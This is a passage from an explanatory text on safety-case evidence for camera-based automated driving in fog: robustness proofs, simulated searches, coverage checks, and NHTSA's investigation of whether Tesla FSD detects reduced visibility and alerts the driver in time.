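| Proof over blended fog images | Average steering error stays within the limit at every strength of the blend | Real fog affects the network no more than the blends do | Compare real images with and without fog from one fixed camera |
| Directed search that found no failure | The search found no crash within the stated ranges | The simulator reproduces the real car's failures | Repeat some of the passed runs on a test track |
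| Tests in 95% of the listed conditions | The tests include most conditions on the list | The list is complete, and one test represents its whole cell | Classify new road recordings and test several images per cell |

To check the proof, an engineer could use an atmospheric test chamber, which produces artificial fog or rain. The camera stays still while the fog fills the chamber, so the clear and foggy images share a viewpoint, which Ghalan and colleagues couldn't achieve with separate drives. The engineer would compute the bound for that view and compare it with the steering change in the chamber's fog. A change larger than the bound would show that the blends are too mild. A smaller change would be encouraging, but a short chamber can't reproduce the way fog hides the road 200 m ahead. The proof also assumes that the car runs the verified network, which the engineer can check by comparing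 the network's weights with those in the vehicle.

When the search finds a failure, engineers record it in the safety case as a hazard, along with its repair and a test that the repair works. A search that finds no failure is harder to use as evidence. If engineers save time by repeating only the simulated failures on the track, they can discover false alarms but will miss false passes, which are runs that pass in simulation and fail on the track. The model car's lidar system passed all eight simulated runs on the difficult track, so this approach would have missed its faults. Engineers should therefore also repeat runs that passed in simulation, especially those that came close to failing. If 30 of these runs, chosen at random, also pass on the track, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share of false passes. Near misses should be counted separately because they aren't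 a random sample.

Suppose the engineer checks the 95% coverage figure by classifying 2,000 new encounters from ordinary driving. If 40 belong to listed conditions that no test included, the untested 5% of conditions accounts for about 2% of real encounters. If another 12 match nothing on the list, the list is incomplete, and the tests cover less than 95% of the conditions on the road.

These three pieces of evidence are not independent if they all come from the same simulator. If the simulator renders fog too thinly, the proof covers the wrong images, the search runs in conditions that are too easy, and the coverage program counts thin fog as thick. One set of real images taken in measured fog may be stronger evidence than another 10,000 simulated runs.

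A simulated pass should stay undecided when the simulator's error could be larger than the safety margin. Suppose a simulated car stops 1.2 m before a pedestrian, but paired track tests show errors of up to 2 m in the simulated stopping position. The pass is then weak evidence that the real car would stop in time. With a margin of 5 m, it probably would. In the 1.2 m case, the developer can run physical tests, improve the simulator or exclude the condition from the ODD.

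Even a complete safety case leaves open how much risk is acceptable. One practitioner who uses these diagrams told Song and colleagues that "safe enough" was still hard to define at the top level, and that the decision can involve ethical, legal and organisational judgement.

### A regulator's case: driver assistance in poor visibility

Excluding fog or glare from the ODD works only if the car can detect them. An open US investigation concerns this ability in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes using cameras but requires the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. Its degradation detection system is supposed to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver.

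The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on October 17, 2024, after reports of four crashes in reduced visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) estimated that 2.4 million vehicles had the system. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The analysis is meant to assess whether the system can detect reduced visibility and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026).

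Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA's finding that, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not give an alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

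Other points are still unconfirmed. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that nine incidents may be connected with the problem and that NHTSA is examining six more. The agency also believes gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. By Tesla's analysis, a later software update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had already had it. These figures don't give a crash rate, which would also require the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility.

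The investigation was still open on July 2, 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more information. The agency's letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), refers to a "potential failure" to detect reduced visibility and alert the driver, so NHTSA had not yet concluded that the system was defective.

At 65 mph, a driver who reacts 1.5 seconds after an alert and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 104 m to stop. In fog with 100 m of visibility, an alert that waits until a stationary car comes into view is too late for the driver to stop before reaching it. The monitor has to respond to the fog itself, before an obstacle comes into view. A safety case that excludes such fog from the ODD therefore needs separate evidence of how often the monitor misses fog of a given density and how many seconds it takes to warn the driver.
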